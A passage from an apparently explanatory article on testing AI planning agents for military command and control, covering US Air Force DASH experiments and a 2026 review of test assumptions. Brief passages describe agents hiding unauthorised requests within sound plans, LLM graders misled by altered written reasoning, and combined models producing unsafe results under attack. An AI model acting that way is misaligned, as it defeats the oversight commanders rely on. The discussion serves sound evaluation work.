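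Errors that share a cause also change the figure. Suppose the agent misreads the order on 2 per cent of tasks and gets every step of those tasks wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Each step still succeeds 98 per cent of the time, but the whole plan now does too. These errors are harder to catch, however, because a check that relies on the same misreading will pass all 20 steps. Running several agents and taking a majority vote may not help either. If three agents are each right 67 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. If all three use the same model and misread the same order, voting does not improve accuracy.

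An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. That doesn't change the 67 per cent, because one mistake has already spoiled the plan, but it can make the result much worse. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks of realistic length and record where the first error occurred, because they can't work out an agent's reliability from the success rate of single steps.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

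The best public figures on military planning software come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. The official accounts do not identify which tools used language models, but they discuss the risk that such models invent facts.

In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, six company teams and one military team watched crews work without software, then had two weeks to build tools that would choose the best available weapon system for each target. The Air Force compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Per plan, the software was about 400 times faster (0.8 seconds against 320).

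Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said, as an example, that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Somebody has to check for such mistakes, and if an officer spends one minute on each of the ten plans, the software's speed advantage shrinks from 400-fold to about fivefold.

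The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as on par with humans'. This is compatible with Claude's remarks, because human plans can be faulty too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could read them all, so any software that ranks them also needs testing.

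| Experiment | Speed with the software | Speed without it | Share of plans judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | 10 plans in 8 seconds | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 70% for one tool, which one change would have raised to over 90% |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool, 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six taskings an hour, by one captain's estimate | One an hour | Not published |
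| DASH, reported in September 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The DASH-3 result appears to strongly favour the software, but the simulation did not fully include weather, the factor Claude had mentioned after DASH-2. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, defines the measure as the share of plans that were "viable and tactically valid", and adds that the organisers saw no hallucinations.

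The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the human planners and given them unfamiliar problems, and one participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the briefing data for it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

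The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool, and the Air Force has not published how many plans it is based on. If 32 of 33 plans were valid, the true rate could be as low as 84 per cent. Selecting the highest score adds to the uncertainty. If seven tools each had a true validity rate of 90 per cent and each produced 33 plans, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one scored 97 per cent or more.

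MASH, the next large experiment, linked three tools from different companies. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended actions against a target, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third built the full plan. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right 91 per cent of the time. A chain of all 13 steps would be right only 67 per cent of the time, unless people or software corrected errors along the way. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund says that early trends showed much faster decisions and that data analysis was still under way.

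According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the latest DASH used a government-owned program that lets the Air Force swap one company's tool for another's. This reduces dependence on any one supplier but creates more systems to test. For example, three tools to choose from at each of three steps make 27 possible chains.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

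In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine whether current methods can deliver such testing. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

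| What ordinary tests assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each | The agent puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sources to search |
| The system's connections stay the same | It may gain new tools, databases or helper agents after the test |
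| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without any declared change |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents pass free text to one another, and their separate plans may conflict |
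| A human can supervise the system | The operator may lack the time or the understanding to intervene |

In one example from command and control, two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans. Neither staff has made a mistake, and both plans may be good. But headquarters that expect to share a plan need to know how far the agent's plans can differ, so testers have to run the same problem many times and report the spread, as well as judge each plan on its merits.

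The other example is an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When one watch officer relieves another, the agent passes on sensor data and its own earlier inferences without marking which is which. If it inferred on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, by Thursday that inference may look like an established fact and may affect where the agent looks next. The software's version number hasn't changed since the test, so nothing prompts a retest.

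Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about an agent's behaviour as a whole. In the terms of an assurance case, the weak part is the argument that links test results to behaviour in the field. Narrower claims may still be possible if the methods behind them mature:

- **The agent works in a stated role and setting.** Testers can sample scenarios from a declared operating envelope, as developers of self-driving cars do. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road network, and the enemy is trying to leave the description.
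- **The agent reached its answer in an acceptable way.** Testers inspect the whole sequence of actions, because a sound final plan can hide an unauthorised request along the way. Language models can help to grade these records, but in one experiment, altering only the agent's written reasoning raised such graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They are better for finding suspicious runs than for certifying a system.
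- **The agent cannot take certain actions without permission.** A separate program checks each command before a tool carries it out. This suits a precise rule, such as "send no orders without an officer's approval", but not a general one such as "follow the commander's intent".
- **Variation between runs stays within a measured range.** Testers repeat tasks with the same model, tools and starting memory. Without this baseline, they can't tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation.

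They also set out claims about tracing a change to its cause, correcting false memories, and testing groups of agents. Groups need their own tests. In one experiment, two models each complied with attackers less than 3 per cent of the time, but attackers who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time.

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents work and from the assumptions in the testing documents, without testing any agents. They also leave open how to show that human supervision works, which matters because operators often trust automated systems too much. Secret programmes may have better testing methods.

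### Evidence with an expiry date

Test evidence about an agent should therefore expire under stated conditions, even if nobody has announced a change. A headquarters might set its test results to expire after 60 days, or sooner if the model, instructions, tools or document collection change. Richard and colleagues also call for a named owner of the remaining uncertainty, so that somebody has to act when the evidence expires.

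Staff can detect a silent change by keeping a frozen copy of the tested agent, with its original memory, and giving both the copy and the working agent some of the same tasks. Suppose the frozen copy succeeds on 180 of 200 tasks and the working agent on 160. If repeated runs of the frozen copy vary only between 175 and 185, the working agent has probably become worse, and its accumulated memory is a likely cause. Staff can test this by clearing parts of the memory and running the tasks again. Clearing all of it might restore the old score but would also remove what makes the agent useful.

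False information is hard to remove from an AI agent's memory. If an intelligence report turns out to be wrong, deleting it leaves in place the summaries, plans and messages to other agents that relied on it. Finding these requires a record of the sources each one used, which agents seldom keep.

Suppliers can also change a system after it has been tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new way for the company's coding agent, Codex, to keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Users could switch this on as an experiment, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. The model would keep its name, but earlier tests would not cover the new default, because an agent that remembers the details of a failed attempt may behave differently from one that has only a summary.

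O'Brien recommends holding the whole system fixed during a test and repeating the test as the system changes. To do this, a military customer needs a contract that lets it keep a particular version and requires notice before the supplier withdraws it. Otherwise the fixed system may stop working when the supplier retires its model. Keeping old versions conflicts with the Pentagon's target of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release, so the repeat tests have to be quick. Comparing the old and new versions on stored tasks, as with the drone's recordings, would help.

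### Do general models cope better with the unexpected?

The case for general models is that they need less retraining. The drone's image model can't recognise a new enemy truck until somebody collects pictures of it, while a language model can read a description of the truck and use it at once. DASH-3 gives this some support. Humans and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages on unfamiliar problems, and the humans often forgot parts of it under pressure. The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study also handled broken tools and changed data formats well, which would stop many ordinary programs.

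But the best DASH-3 tool received data that its developers had already cleaned, and the teams had built their tools for the experiment, so the best tool's score is weak evidence that a general model could handle a messy, unfamiliar problem unaided. General models also have odd weaknesses, such as sensitivity to rewording and, in vision-language models, to stretched images.

None of these studies gave a general model and a narrow one the same unfamiliar military task. General models are probably better when the new information comes in words and someone has time to check the answer. For a fixed task repeated thousands of times, such as finding vehicles in drone video, a narrow model is easier to test, and its test results stay valid for longer. It can fail badly in snow, but testers can measure that failure before winter.
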